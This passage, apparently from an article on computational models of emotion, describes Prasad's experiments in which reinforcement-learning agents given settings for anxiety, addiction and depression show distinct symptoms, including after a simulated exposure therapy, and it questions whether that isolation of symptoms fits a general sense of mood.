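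Prasad then tried a version of exposure therapy, in which the safe route carried a penalty that gradually fell to zero. Afterwards, the agents chose the goal near danger 93% of the time, compared with 73% for agents that had never been anxious. The treatment may therefore have created a new habit as well as removing the old one.

A lasting habit of avoiding one route need not affect any other behaviour, so it does not by itself amount to a low mood. In a three-dimensional version of the experiment, agents with the addiction setting spent most of their time at the "drug" but moved around as much as before, while those with the depression setting stopped moving and did not seek the drug. Prasad considers it a success that each setting produced only its own symptom. In an agent with a general estimate of favourability, however, one bad experience should affect several kinds of behaviour at once.
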